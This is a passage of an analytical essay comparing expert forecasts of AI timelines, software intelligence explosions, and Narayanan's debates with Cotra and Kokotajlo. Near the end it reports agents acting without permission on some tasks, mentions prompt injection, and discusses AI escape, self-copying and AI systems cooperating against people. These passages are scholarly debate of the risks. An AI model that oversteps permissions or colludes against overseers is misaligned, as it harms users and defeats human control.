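In the podcast, Erdil used chess to illustrate the last step. A club player is rated about 1,200 on the Elo scale, and a world champion about 2,800. Moving a chess program from one level to the other took about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power, counting better software as extra computing power. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, and no one's body is 100,000 times as energy-efficient as someone else's, so a gap that large in chess suggests that evolution never optimised people for it.

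Erdil gave no source for the figure, but his conclusion doesn't depend on its accuracy. The figure implies about 96 rating points for each doubling of computing power. Even at 200 points per doubling, the gap would still be 256-fold.

The comparison itself has a more serious flaw. Erdil had said in his 2024 essay that it should hold training time equal, but world champions have practised for most of their lives and club players have not. Part of the gap therefore reflects practice and is little evidence about evolution. To complete the argument, Erdil would also need to know how much more computing power a machine needs to go from a clumsy person's skill to a deft person's at a task such as assembling furniture, Barnett's example of something almost everyone can do. He gave no such figure.

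Language fits the method less well. People vary little in fluency, which suggests that machines should find language difficult, but chatbots became fluent before robots could do housework. Erdil attributes this to language being new in evolutionary terms and to AI being able to learn from far more text than any person reads. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean that abundant data can outweigh a lack of variation. His answer about the trillion tokens implies that the same could happen with agency. It is also unclear whether people vary little in agency, since Erdil's essay describes large-scale management as a skill in which they differ enormously.

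*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, points out that if the paradox were true, people could predict AI's next abilities from how hard tasks are for humans. The familiar examples are a poor test of the paradox because people remember the surprising ones. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, but nobody cites it as evidence against the paradox. Erdil recommends treating this method of prediction as one signal among many, which seems about right.

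### "Update all the way"

Since the 2023 dialogue, Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job had moved from 40 years away to about 30 (from about 2063 to 2055). Barnett asked whether Erdil had significantly lengthened his forecast at any point in the past three years. If every change had shortened it, Barnett said, Erdil should perhaps "update all the way" now to Barnett's dates, or even Kokotajlo's.

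Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. Before he knew much about AI, he might have put 30 percent growth 200 years away, while Barnett would have put it in the late twenty-first century. They may have responded to the same evidence in the same way from different starting points. Later he mentioned, as some evidence for longer timelines, that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had been less impressive than he expected, and larger and more expensive to run.

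Barnett's challenge relies on the rule behind the 2023 crux scores, that a forecast must equal the average of its possible later values. The rule allows several changes in a row in the same direction. If each change is equally likely to go either way, two changes will go the same way half the time, and five will do so about 6 percent of the time. Erdil had changed his forecast on the same question only once, since his 200 years referred to economic growth.

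The case against Erdil is slightly stronger than a coin toss suggests. His own forecast implies that human-level AI probably won't arrive by 2030, and his median moves later when an early date passes uneventfully. Most of the time, then, he should expect to lengthen his forecast a little. But Barnett's alternative was risky too. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* recounts how forecasts shortened in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then lengthened again. Anyone who had updated all the way in March 2025 might soon have had to reverse the change.

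### What would change their minds

AI companies' revenue had changed Erdil's views more than anything models had done in mathematics. He had expected the companies' growth to slow as they got bigger, but he now thought OpenAI's revenue would reach about $12 billion in 2025. The company's internal forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer seemed implausible to him.

Rapid improvement on a test of agency that he trusted would change his view even more. He suggested *Pokémon* games, preferably ones for which the models had seen no guide and had to work out what to do. In 2023 he had agreed to nearly the same test, whether an AI could learn an unfamiliar type of video game.

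Erdil and Barnett did not settle on an equivalent test for Barnett. He accepted nearly every limitation Erdil described but expected developers to fix them, and he said his extrapolation relied heavily on intuition. He admitted it gave him pause that models still did not stay coherent over long tasks, though people had been predicting for some time that they soon would. However, he did not name a result that would lengthen his forecast or say how long the problems would have to last before he changed his mind.

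### Sevilla and Edelman's forecast to 2040

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2025, when its director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, recorded a forecast up to 2040. One of them expected AI to do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people in 2035, and the other in 2034. The 2034 date came from extending the trend in computing power. By 2030, the largest training run would use about a thousand times as much computation as those of 2025, which might be enough to automate the writing of code. Tasks for which humans are "particularly well optimized", such as fine motor control and staying coherent, would take longer. This is Moravec's argument again, but in this forecast such tasks add only about four years and a further hundredfold increase in computation.

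The date of 2034 was a most likely year, not a median, and the two can be far apart. Erdil's most likely period was the five years after March 2025, but his median was 30 years away. Even allowing for this, the forecasts differ. The speaker who chose 2035 gave a 90 percent range ending between 2045 and 2050, which leaves about 5 percent for later dates. Erdil put at least half his probability after 2050 on the similar question of when AI could do any remote job. Their odds of a date after 2050 therefore differ by a factor of 19 or more.

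Sevilla and Edelman expected economic growth to reach about 10 percent a year at that point. They estimated that Americans spend about 30 percent of their working time on tasks that need no physical presence, and thought that automating these over a decade might be enough. But by their own rule of thumb, automating 1 percent of tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth, so automating 30 percent over ten years would add three points and bring growth to only about 5 percent. The formula from the Clancy and Besiroglu debate gives about 6 percent if automated work cannot replace human work at all, and nearly 10 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Their forecast therefore depends on this elasticity, which Clancy and Besiroglu did not settle.

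They also disagreed with each other about diffusion. One expected firms to keep paying engineers to review AI-written code. The other thought reviewers would soon find no mistakes and stop looking, and that cheaper competitors would do without reviewers because customers could not tell the difference. They named three open questions for the years after 2035: how quickly companies can build robots, how much a thousand times as many researchers would speed up science, and how much more an AI could achieve if it were far more intelligent than any person. Their scenario has hundreds of millions of robots at work by 2038, but they do not trust their forecast from 2040 on.

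## Epoch researchers and Forethought on a software-only intelligence explosion

In March 2025, the same month as Erdil and Barnett's podcast, Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in it that once AI can do all the work of AI research, better software alone could produce dramatically more advanced AI within months, without any new chips. Davidson had also built the kind of model that Erdil partly trusted in the 2023 dialogue. Erdil, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI thought such an explosion would run short of computing power.

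This exchange took place in papers, blog posts and comment threads, and in April 2025 Patel put much the same argument to Erdil and Besiroglu, who had just left Epoch. Nobody organised or moderated the exchange, but both sides used the same model of research and much of the same data, so they could identify where they disagreed more precisely than most participants in earlier exchanges.

### How r separates an explosion from a fizzle

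Eth and Davidson define software as everything that improves AI apart from hardware, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so the feedback loop can work without new hardware.

Suppose a company's chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, because the easiest improvements are gone, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Eth and Davidson call this slowdown a fizzle. If the second doubling takes only three papers, though, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and doublings keep getting faster as long as each needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

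Outside this example, they use a number called r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. The time each doubling takes follows from r:

1. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of total effort, so total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Because total effort grows by the same factor every time, the effort spent within each doubling also grows by 2^(1/r).
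3. The number of AI researchers doubles with each doubling of efficiency.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before at r = 1.2, and about 1.19 times as long at r = 0.8. If the first doubling takes 30 days, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration, the next three take 27, 24 and 21 days at r = 1.2, and 36, 42 and 50 days at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2 this implies infinitely many doublings in about nine months, so software would reach some physical limit first. At r = 0.8 it implies about seven doublings in a year.

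Seven doublings are still more than a hundredfold improvement. Eth and Davidson point out that even at r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they compare to the current yearly gain from software and chips together. Progress that eventually fizzles out could therefore look much like an explosion for several months.

Eth and Davidson also expect r to fall as software approaches its limits, but they doubt that those limits lie just above human ability. The largest AI systems of the time had used close to 10²⁶ calculations in training, about a hundred times as many as a human brain performs by the age of 30. Erdil had used nearly the same comparison to argue that the brain has better algorithms for many things. Eth and Davidson conclude from it that AI software has much room to improve.

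### Published estimates of r

In 2024 Besiroglu and his Epoch AI colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software and summarised the results in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought's researchers acknowledge drawing heavily on this work.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
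|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (the program Stockfish) | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 90 percent range 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Data efficiency of AI that learns by trial and error | 1.6 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Not significantly above 1 |
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Two estimates from similar methods |

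Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because Stockfish's developers test every proposed change and so have a detailed record of both effort and gains. That record measures effort in tests, so 0.83 is closer to a return on experiments than a return on researchers. For the other four kinds of software, Epoch had only an average rate of progress to compare with the number of people publishing in the field, so each estimate depends on a single data point. The image recognition figure is also based on the compute needed to train a system, while the threshold of 1 strictly applies to the compute needed to run one.

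Eth and Davidson start from these figures and raise them. They argue that methods applied after training, such as fine-tuning, could double r, and that new abilities, which the efficiency figures leave out, could double it again. Their best guess is that r lies between about 1 and 4, "though with high uncertainty". Together, the two adjustments would raise even the chess estimate to 3.3. The first is based partly on an informal estimate by Anthropic. The second is based on the observation that new abilities have done more for AI's usefulness than cheaper versions of old ones, which is probably true but hard to convert into a factor of two.

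Even without the adjustments, the Epoch team found it very plausible that r is above 1 for software. They did not call this strong evidence for an explosion because software and hardware had always improved together. In a June 2025 forum post, *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale argued that since both sides accepted that r might be high enough, the dispute depended on whether research labour can replace computing power.

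### Whether research can outrun its supply of chips

Besiroglu told Patel that the logic of the feedback loop seemed fine if research needed only thinking, though even then the estimates of r left it unclear whether progress would accelerate. His main doubt concerned experiments, which need chips. Traditional software had improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly as fast as hardware, and progress in AI software had sped up just when companies began to use far more computing power. Companies with many chips also tended to produce more new algorithms than universities did. Several of the most important algorithms, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were ways of making better use of chips.

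Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Erdil answered that a shortage of either thinking or computing power can hold research back. A badly run company wastes its chips, so a smaller rival can win, but this doesn't show what would happen if AI multiplied the thinking many times while the chips stayed the same. He was right, and the same point weakens Besiroglu's evidence, which all comes from years when computing power grew faster than the number of researchers.

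In an earlier post, Epoch had quantified the objection using the elasticity of substitution that Clancy and Besiroglu had left unsettled in 2023. Economists have estimated it at 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If AI research resembled manufacturing, Epoch argued, a software-only explosion would end after less than a tenfold improvement.

Besiroglu had argued against Clancy that plentiful automated work could largely make up for a shortage of human work. Now he argued that plentiful AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of chips. These positions are compatible because an economy that grows explosively also builds more chips and factories. Erdil told Patel that the case for a feedback loop gets much stronger once hardware grows along with software.

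Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* adds a second shortage, of real-world data. It also notes that popular arguments that AI will replace remote workers in much less than ten years depend on a software-only explosion. Erdil and Barnett's view of where AI's value will come from, which they also set out in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is compatible with expecting an explosion.

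### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, called limited computing power the best objection to his view and worked out what Epoch's number implied. If labour and chips matter equally today, an elasticity of 0.7 means an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make software progress at most about six times as fast. Efficiency would then double every month instead of every six months, which is only the fast end of the pace Eth and Davidson expected at the start. At an elasticity of 0.83 the limit is 32-fold, and at 0.91 it is about a thousandfold.

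He gave many reasons to think the elasticity is higher in AI research than in a factory. Economists measure it where the ratio of workers to machines varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates are also based on adding workers, while AI systems doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

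His strongest reason is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. A lab whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so the input that Epoch had held fixed would grow.

A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and those take more compute as the models grow. Davidson replied that the largest training runs had grown faster than the supply of chips over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed. This is evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but the number of researchers also grew over those years, which may have hidden the effect of the shortage.

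Davidson concluded that the elasticity probably lies between 0.83 and 1, so that computing power would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computation within a year on fixed hardware. That is about 17 doublings, or more than eight years of progress at one doubling every six months. In the simple model above, the gain takes about eight months if r = 1.2, but fewer than half of those doublings happen within a year if r = 0.8. Davidson was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch. Epoch's researchers gave no probability for the same event, so the size of any disagreement is unknown.

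One LessWrong commenter argued that Davidson should move further from Epoch's figure. The computing power available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and the research workforce perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter argued, one of them should long ago have become nearly worthless at the margin, yet companies still paid heavily for both. Davidson called this argument compelling against the simple version of the model, but thought it weaker if the scarce input is the number of large experiments, which had changed much less.

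Another reader objected that because an AI gains skill from experience, an explosion might produce systems that think very fast but remain novices wherever data are scarce. The reply in the thread was that an intelligence explosion needs only experience of AI research, which many copies of an AI can gather in parallel.

### What the companies' spending reveals

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to directly measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

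They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which would allow an explosion. When they counted large experiments instead, they got −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The estimate of zero deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this assumption made the number of large experiments a company could run constant in their data. The higher estimate uses the same assumption, and both come from 27 observations.

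Whitfill then returned to r with Anson Ho of Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated that each year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency tripled. Weighting computing at two thirds, its rough share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96. Their estimates from counting published papers were higher, mostly above 1. They thought both methods might understate r by leaving out research done elsewhere, such as in universities, where effort has probably grown more slowly.

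Holding computing power fixed requires a larger correction. Even if the elasticity is exactly 1, so that chips impose no absolute limit, extra AI researchers raise only the labour part of the research effort. If computing has a weight of two thirds, r must be multiplied by one third, which brings all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r below 1.

How high r must be for an explosion depends on that weight:

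| Weight of computing power in research | Where the weight comes from | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The simplest model, in which only thinking matters | 1 |
| 0.32 | AI researchers' guesses, as Patel reported them | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | Davidson's assumption | 2 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's estimate | 3 |

The weight of 0.32 comes from a survey in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much they would slow down with a thirtieth of their computing power. They said they would make about a third as much progress. Erdil distrusted such answers because one researcher with few chips still benefits from discoveries by others who have many. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 includes values above and below every threshold in the table, so both sides' positions fit the published numbers.

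### Early AGI and the missing experiment

Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027. Besiroglu said "quite high", because so little extra computing power would be available by then that much of the progress must have come from software. Eth and Davidson reach a similar conclusion, arguing that the sooner AI automates research, the less r will have fallen. The dispute is therefore partly about timing. Besiroglu and Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work only around 2040 to 2045, when the conditions for an explosion would be worse.

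Both sides also agree that they most need to know how much faster software improves when research labour grows enormously and computing power does not. Erdil said in April 2025 that the relevant experiment, cutting a whole company's or industry's computing power to a thirtieth, "was never run". Besiroglu knew of AI companies that give their training teams different amounts of computing power and staff, but he thought none of them had published the results, and he asked them to do so. He said even those results would not change his mind much, because only a very lopsided expansion would be informative and companies rarely let one input far outgrow the other.

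Ho and Whitfill later proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much of past software progress came from better data. If data accounted for a large share, an explosion would be less likely. One reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that ordinary machine learning research already covers much of this, and would rather study what prevents AI from doing each task in AI research. Ho and Whitfill warned that the most informative test, at the scale of the largest models, takes as much computing power as training one, so very few organisations could run it.

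## Narayanan's exchanges with Cotra and Kokotajlo, 2025

Epoch AI and Forethought argued about what would happen inside an AI company once AI did the company's research, but Arvind Narayanan bases his case for slow change on how AI is used outside the company. He claims that AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use, so it cannot advance much faster than people adopt it in their work. In 2025 he defended this claim in an exchange with Ajeya Cotra, which *Asterisk* published in April, and in a podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo in June. Cotra and Kokotajlo had both taken part in the 2023 dialogue on remote work.

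### The real-world speed limit

Cotra and Narayanan began *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* with the example of an AI that books travel. To become dependable, it has to learn from real failures. This slows development because the developer has to wait for failures to happen, and customers may not want them on their own trips. Cotra thought this was why companies were selling narrow products with a lot of hand-written code for unusual cases. Narayanan agreed with most of her summary, but he thought AI could learn to handle unusual cases too. It would often have to do so inside real organisations doing real work, which limits how fast it can progress.

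He added that mistakes are more serious in some tasks than in others. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, more useful than an agent that shops, because it produces text and doesn't take expensive actions.

Cotra asked what would happen if AI learned how to learn. Companies could train it on games, code and simulations, where data are plentiful, and it might then need little practice at messier tasks. She supposed, for illustration, that ten million rounds of video games might cut the real-world examples needed to train AI as a lawyer or machine learning engineer from ten million to 10,000. The speed limit would still exist, but AI would become competent with a thousandth of the real-world experience. Narayanan agreed that this was the right thing to watch for.

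He doubted that it would happen soon, and gave the example of playing rock-paper-scissors with each new model. He lets the model go first, so he wins every time. When he asks why he is so good at the game, a model may answer that he must be reading robot minds. It has not learned that players normally throw at the same moment, while a chat goes in turns. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered that he was choosing moves to beat its own, but its answer still confused the turns. Narayanan's intuition was that better reasoning would not make up for missing context, though he said experimental evidence could persuade him otherwise.

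The speed limit probably matters least for AI research, the one task on which an intelligence explosion depends, because an AI company's AI can practise on the company's own real projects. Building on this, Cotra worried most that companies would use AI for AI and chip research, earn just enough from products to keep investors interested, and not bother to build a good personal assistant until the research had made it easy. The effects on everyone else would then come late and suddenly.

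Narayanan called this a fair concern but thought it unlikely, since he expected much of the learning to require deployment. He also thought that AI companies had had to work harder on products than they had hoped.

### The capability-reliability gap

Narayanan recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected working AI assistants within a week because they thought ability was the only thing missing. An agent can be capable of a task but not do it reliably, a problem Narayanan calls the capability-reliability gap. Few people would let an agent use their credit card unsupervised if it booked the right flight only nine times out of ten.

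Cotra suspected that people misunderstood the gap. In her view, AI was already superhuman at some tasks, such as coding, but below human level at noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once those abilities caught up, reliability might improve quickly, without years of collecting data on every kind of failure. Narayanan granted that the idea of the gap did not imply it would close slowly, but he thought slow progress was the most likely outcome.

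In February 2026 he and his colleagues published measurements. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, describe tests of agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 18 months. The agents did general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and simulated customer service from another called TauBench. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were. The full paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), borrows its definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. It asks four things about an agent:

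- Consistency: does it behave the same way each time under the same conditions?
- Robustness: does it cope when conditions change?
- Predictability: can it tell when it is likely to fail?
- Safety: how bad are its failures?

Accuracy rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability rose only modestly. Agents handled server crashes well but did much worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

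The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. The preprint's consistency formula mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which keeps the results up to date, replaced it with (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, which is why the tracker's least accurate agent, with 17 percent of tasks solved, has a higher consistency score than ten of the other fourteen. Consistency scores have therefore risen slowly partly because agents that used to fail a task every time now sometimes succeed, which most users would count as an improvement.

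The choice of scale also affects how far reliability appears to lag accuracy. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 percent and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, which makes ratios the fair comparison. From the lowest score to the highest, the error rate falls 4.2-fold and the shortfall in reliability (its distance from a perfect 1) falls 2.4-fold, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest. The reliability score averages several measures, so 0.87 doesn't mean that an agent fails 13 percent of the time.

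Cotra thought that the ability to notice one's own errors might unlock reliability, but this ability had not clearly improved. According to Princeton, recent models have become noticeably better calibrated, while their ability to tell their successes from their failures has improved on some tests and worsened on others. Good calibration doesn't require that ability. An agent that solves 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence on every one is well calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which tasks it will get wrong. The results are consistent with Cotra's explanation, since reliability had not improved much either, but they don't show the rapid progress that would have confirmed it.

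The researchers name several ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running any experiments. Accuracy might also become so high that unpredictable errors stop mattering. They think unsupervised high-stakes work would require 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy, and they do not believe agents are on course for it. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it could still improve quickly. A straight line through their own data reaches perfect reliability in three years, though they reject that projection because they expect the last few percent to be the hardest.

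### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan thought the yes-or-no questions on forecasting sites were too narrow to test a claim like the speed limit. He preferred to list indicators on which two worldviews differ, collect data, and let people judge which worldview fits the data better. Cotra proposed several indicators, and he responded to them.

| Observation | Narayanan's reaction in April 2025 |
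|---|---|
| Skills learned in games transfer to open-ended tasks, or simulations become truly convincing | Counts strongly against the speed limit |
| A real-world skill, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, developed wholly or mostly in a lab | The most convincing kind of experiment |
| A general personal assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026, sends e-mails and books flights | A big shift; he would want to know how so many barriers fell so fast |
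| AI companies give their AI authority over broad areas, up to leading teams, making purchases and moving large sums | Really strong evidence, which would change many of his views |

If a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, that would convince him even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

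The assistant is the indicator that has come closest to being met. OpenClaw, a program that people control from their usual chat apps, became popular in early 2026. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, its users have it send e-mails, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars, and book and check into flights, which is nearly the list that Cotra gave. However, it doesn't quite work out of the box, because users often have to give it better tools before it can do something new. It can also be dangerous if used carelessly. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that many users had exposed its control page to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that an outsider could then read every password and key the assistant used, impersonate its owner and quietly copy data.

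Narayanan had listed several barriers to such an assistant, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which text that an AI reads contains instructions that hijack it. OpenClaw's popularity suggests that some users will put up with some of these problems, but reliability measurements suggest that developers have not solved them. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable, though it had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 or anything newer. According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, an article about the study, the two tested models committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as acting without permission, on 6 and 12 percent of tasks. By October 2026, three months before its deadline, the indicator was perhaps half met.

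The best public evidence of how much authority AI has inside AI companies is Anthropic's own figure for the share of research led by its AI, which rose from 1 to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026. Cotra had said to look for a rise this fast, but she had described AI running teams and spending money across a whole company, while the figure covers research work. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

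The remaining two indicators are harder to judge, because neither Cotra nor Narayanan defined how much transfer would be enough or who would certify that a skill came from a lab. In the February 2026 article, Narayanan and his co-authors still treated transfer as an open question. They did not know whether general training methods would improve agents across the board or whether each weakness would need its own painstaking work. Success at programming is little evidence about work involving weddings or legal clients, because code was one of Cotra's examples of easy data, although programming can look like a lab-built skill because a computer can check whether code runs.

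Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that his framework was correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and that he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. He evidently did not think the indicators had gone against him, but he is also the person who decides whether they have. His proposal included human judgment from the start, but he and Cotra did not choose an outside judge.

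### Warning signs and transparency

Cotra and Narayanan agreed most readily about transparency. Cotra said she would ideally see how AI companies used their own systems, through logs, staff surveys and experiments measuring how much faster people worked. Narayanan strongly supported requiring companies to disclose this information. He argued that disclosure rules would restrict companies less than a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, and asked why anyone would pursue a ban before securing disclosure.

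In an interview with Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Cotra asked AI companies to report their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they had released the model. She also wanted them to report what share of their code changes AI had mostly written and mostly reviewed, and how much decision-making they had handed over to AI. She wanted these measures because test scores reach their ceiling before anyone feels alarmed, while faster discoveries by researchers would be a clear signal but a late one. She thought AI might become uncontrollably powerful perhaps a year or less after AI research was automated. By the time of the interview, she had moved her forecast for AI that beats the best experts at any remote computer task to the early 2030s.

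Narayanan and Cotra wanted the same information, but he thought it would help keep progress gradual, while she thought it might reveal that progress wasn't gradual. When she asked why he expected plenty of warning, he gave three reasons. He thought that progress was continuous by default, and that researchers could make it more so by measuring the right things. He also argued that without the assumption of continuity, policy debates would end up with arguments structured like "aliens might land tomorrow, so we should take costly precautions now." This last reason explains why a policymaker would like progress to be gradual, but it isn't evidence that it will be.

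The same difference shaped their views of dangerous abilities. Narayanan wanted society to assume that every AI model could escape and copy itself, and to build defences against weak models, then strengthen those defences as models improved. He argued that if governments relied on preventing escape instead, the first model to escape might be a very strong one that the world had no practice at dealing with. Cotra doubted that defences would keep up, because powerful AI systems with the wrong goals might cooperate against people instead of policing one another. Narayanan said he would worry if cybersecurity shifted towards attackers as AI improved. He saw no sign of this at the time. To measure the balance, he wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that the US military research agency DARPA ran until 2016.

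Cotra then asked Narayanan how he would respond if an experiment showed that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox. He said he would first tighten controls on the materials they needed, and he called pausing AI one of the least effective responses. When she pressed him on what to do in the meantime, he conceded that some kind of pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and attackers couldn't switch to an equally good open model. Cotra pointed out that meeting the second condition might require restricting open models years in advance. Narayanan thought the evidence did not justify that, and said governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of risks that nobody had quantified.

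Cotra also noticed that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. Narayanan's estimate of decades was for AI to reach the most cautious users, in fields such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first disaster might happen, and criminals can use AI without waiting for regulators. Narayanan agreed that companies would one day have to leave much of their strategy to AI to compete, as they now have to use the internet. He expected this to take decades and thought it pointless to plan for, much as nobody in the 1770s could have planned for electricity.

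### The podcast debate with Kokotajlo

Limitless Podcast released *AI DEBATE* on 4 June 2025. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, also run the cryptocurrency show *Bankless*. They had seven topics to cover in about 70 minutes and were not sure they would reach them all.

Kokotajlo first asked Narayanan what he would write if he had a year to produce his own alternative to *AI 2027*. Narayanan replied that 2027 would look more or less like 2025 and that big differences would take decades. In the software industry, for example, he said AI might make programs so cheap to write that companies would order a separate one for each team, and software engineers would spend their time finding out what clients wanted. He declined to describe the whole world because he thought too much depended on people's choices.

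Kokotajlo said that he also expected 2027 to look like 2025, because in his scenario the wider economy changes only in 2028. Little economic change in 2027 would therefore not help decide between his view and Narayanan's. Testing the two views before 2028 requires evidence from inside the AI companies, which Cotra wanted transparency to provide.

They spent longer on superintelligence. Narayanan argued that most tasks are like writing, not chess. People lose to computers at chess because they can't calculate enough. Writers are held back by what people know about the world, disagreement over what good writing is, and a limit to how persuasive any text can be, and more computation helps little with these. Kokotajlo replied that his definition required only that an AI be at least slightly better than the best humans at every important cognitive task. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would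 transform anything.

Kokotajlo first answered for AI research. The *AI 2027* team had estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would speed up that research about 25-fold. The estimate drew partly on Kokotajlo's survey about research with a thirtieth of the chips, because AI researchers running at 30 times human speed are like a company that works 30 times as fast but has only a thirtieth of the chips. The answers Patel reported give only a tenfold speedup. The rest must come from the team's other method, a search for efficiencies at each step of research, which Kokotajlo mentioned only briefly.

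Kokotajlo based his estimate for the wider economy on comparisons. He said that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and that the United States converted its factories quickly in the Second World War. AI better than the best managers might do such a conversion three to five times as fast, which he put at about a year. Narayanan answered, much as Clancy had answered Besiroglu, that the slowest step limits the whole. A fast surgeon doesn't make a hospital fast, and looking up facts on the internet instead of in a library did not make office work ten times as productive. Kokotajlo replied that he was comparing complete projects, so his figure already included the steps that slow them down. That is a reasonable reply for delays inside a company, but it is weaker for delays that SpaceX and Boeing share, such as those caused by suppliers and regulators. A single pair of companies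 also can't show how much faster a whole economy could go.

The hosts then asked about Narayanan's distinction between capability, which is what an AI can do, and power, which is what people allow it to do. Narayanan thought that hospitals, banks, law firms and schools would decide how much power AI got, and that existing law would make them careful. A Canadian ruling had made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and a start-up was already selling insurance against such errors. Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power are separate in principle, and that most firms were rightly cautious at the time. But he expected a company with superintelligent AI to persuade the government that it must use the technology everywhere or lose to China, and he called this a crux of the disagreement.

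Kokotajlo illustrated the danger by imagining that a million aliens land, each slightly better than the best human at everything, and that their number doubles every six months. He said they would outnumber people within a few years; at that rate it would take 13 doublings, or six and a half years. Narayanan replied that people could choose not to let AI multiply and act unsupervised. He added that framing the issue as humans against AI was itself dangerous, because it assumed that all AI systems would work together, when developers could use some to guard against others.

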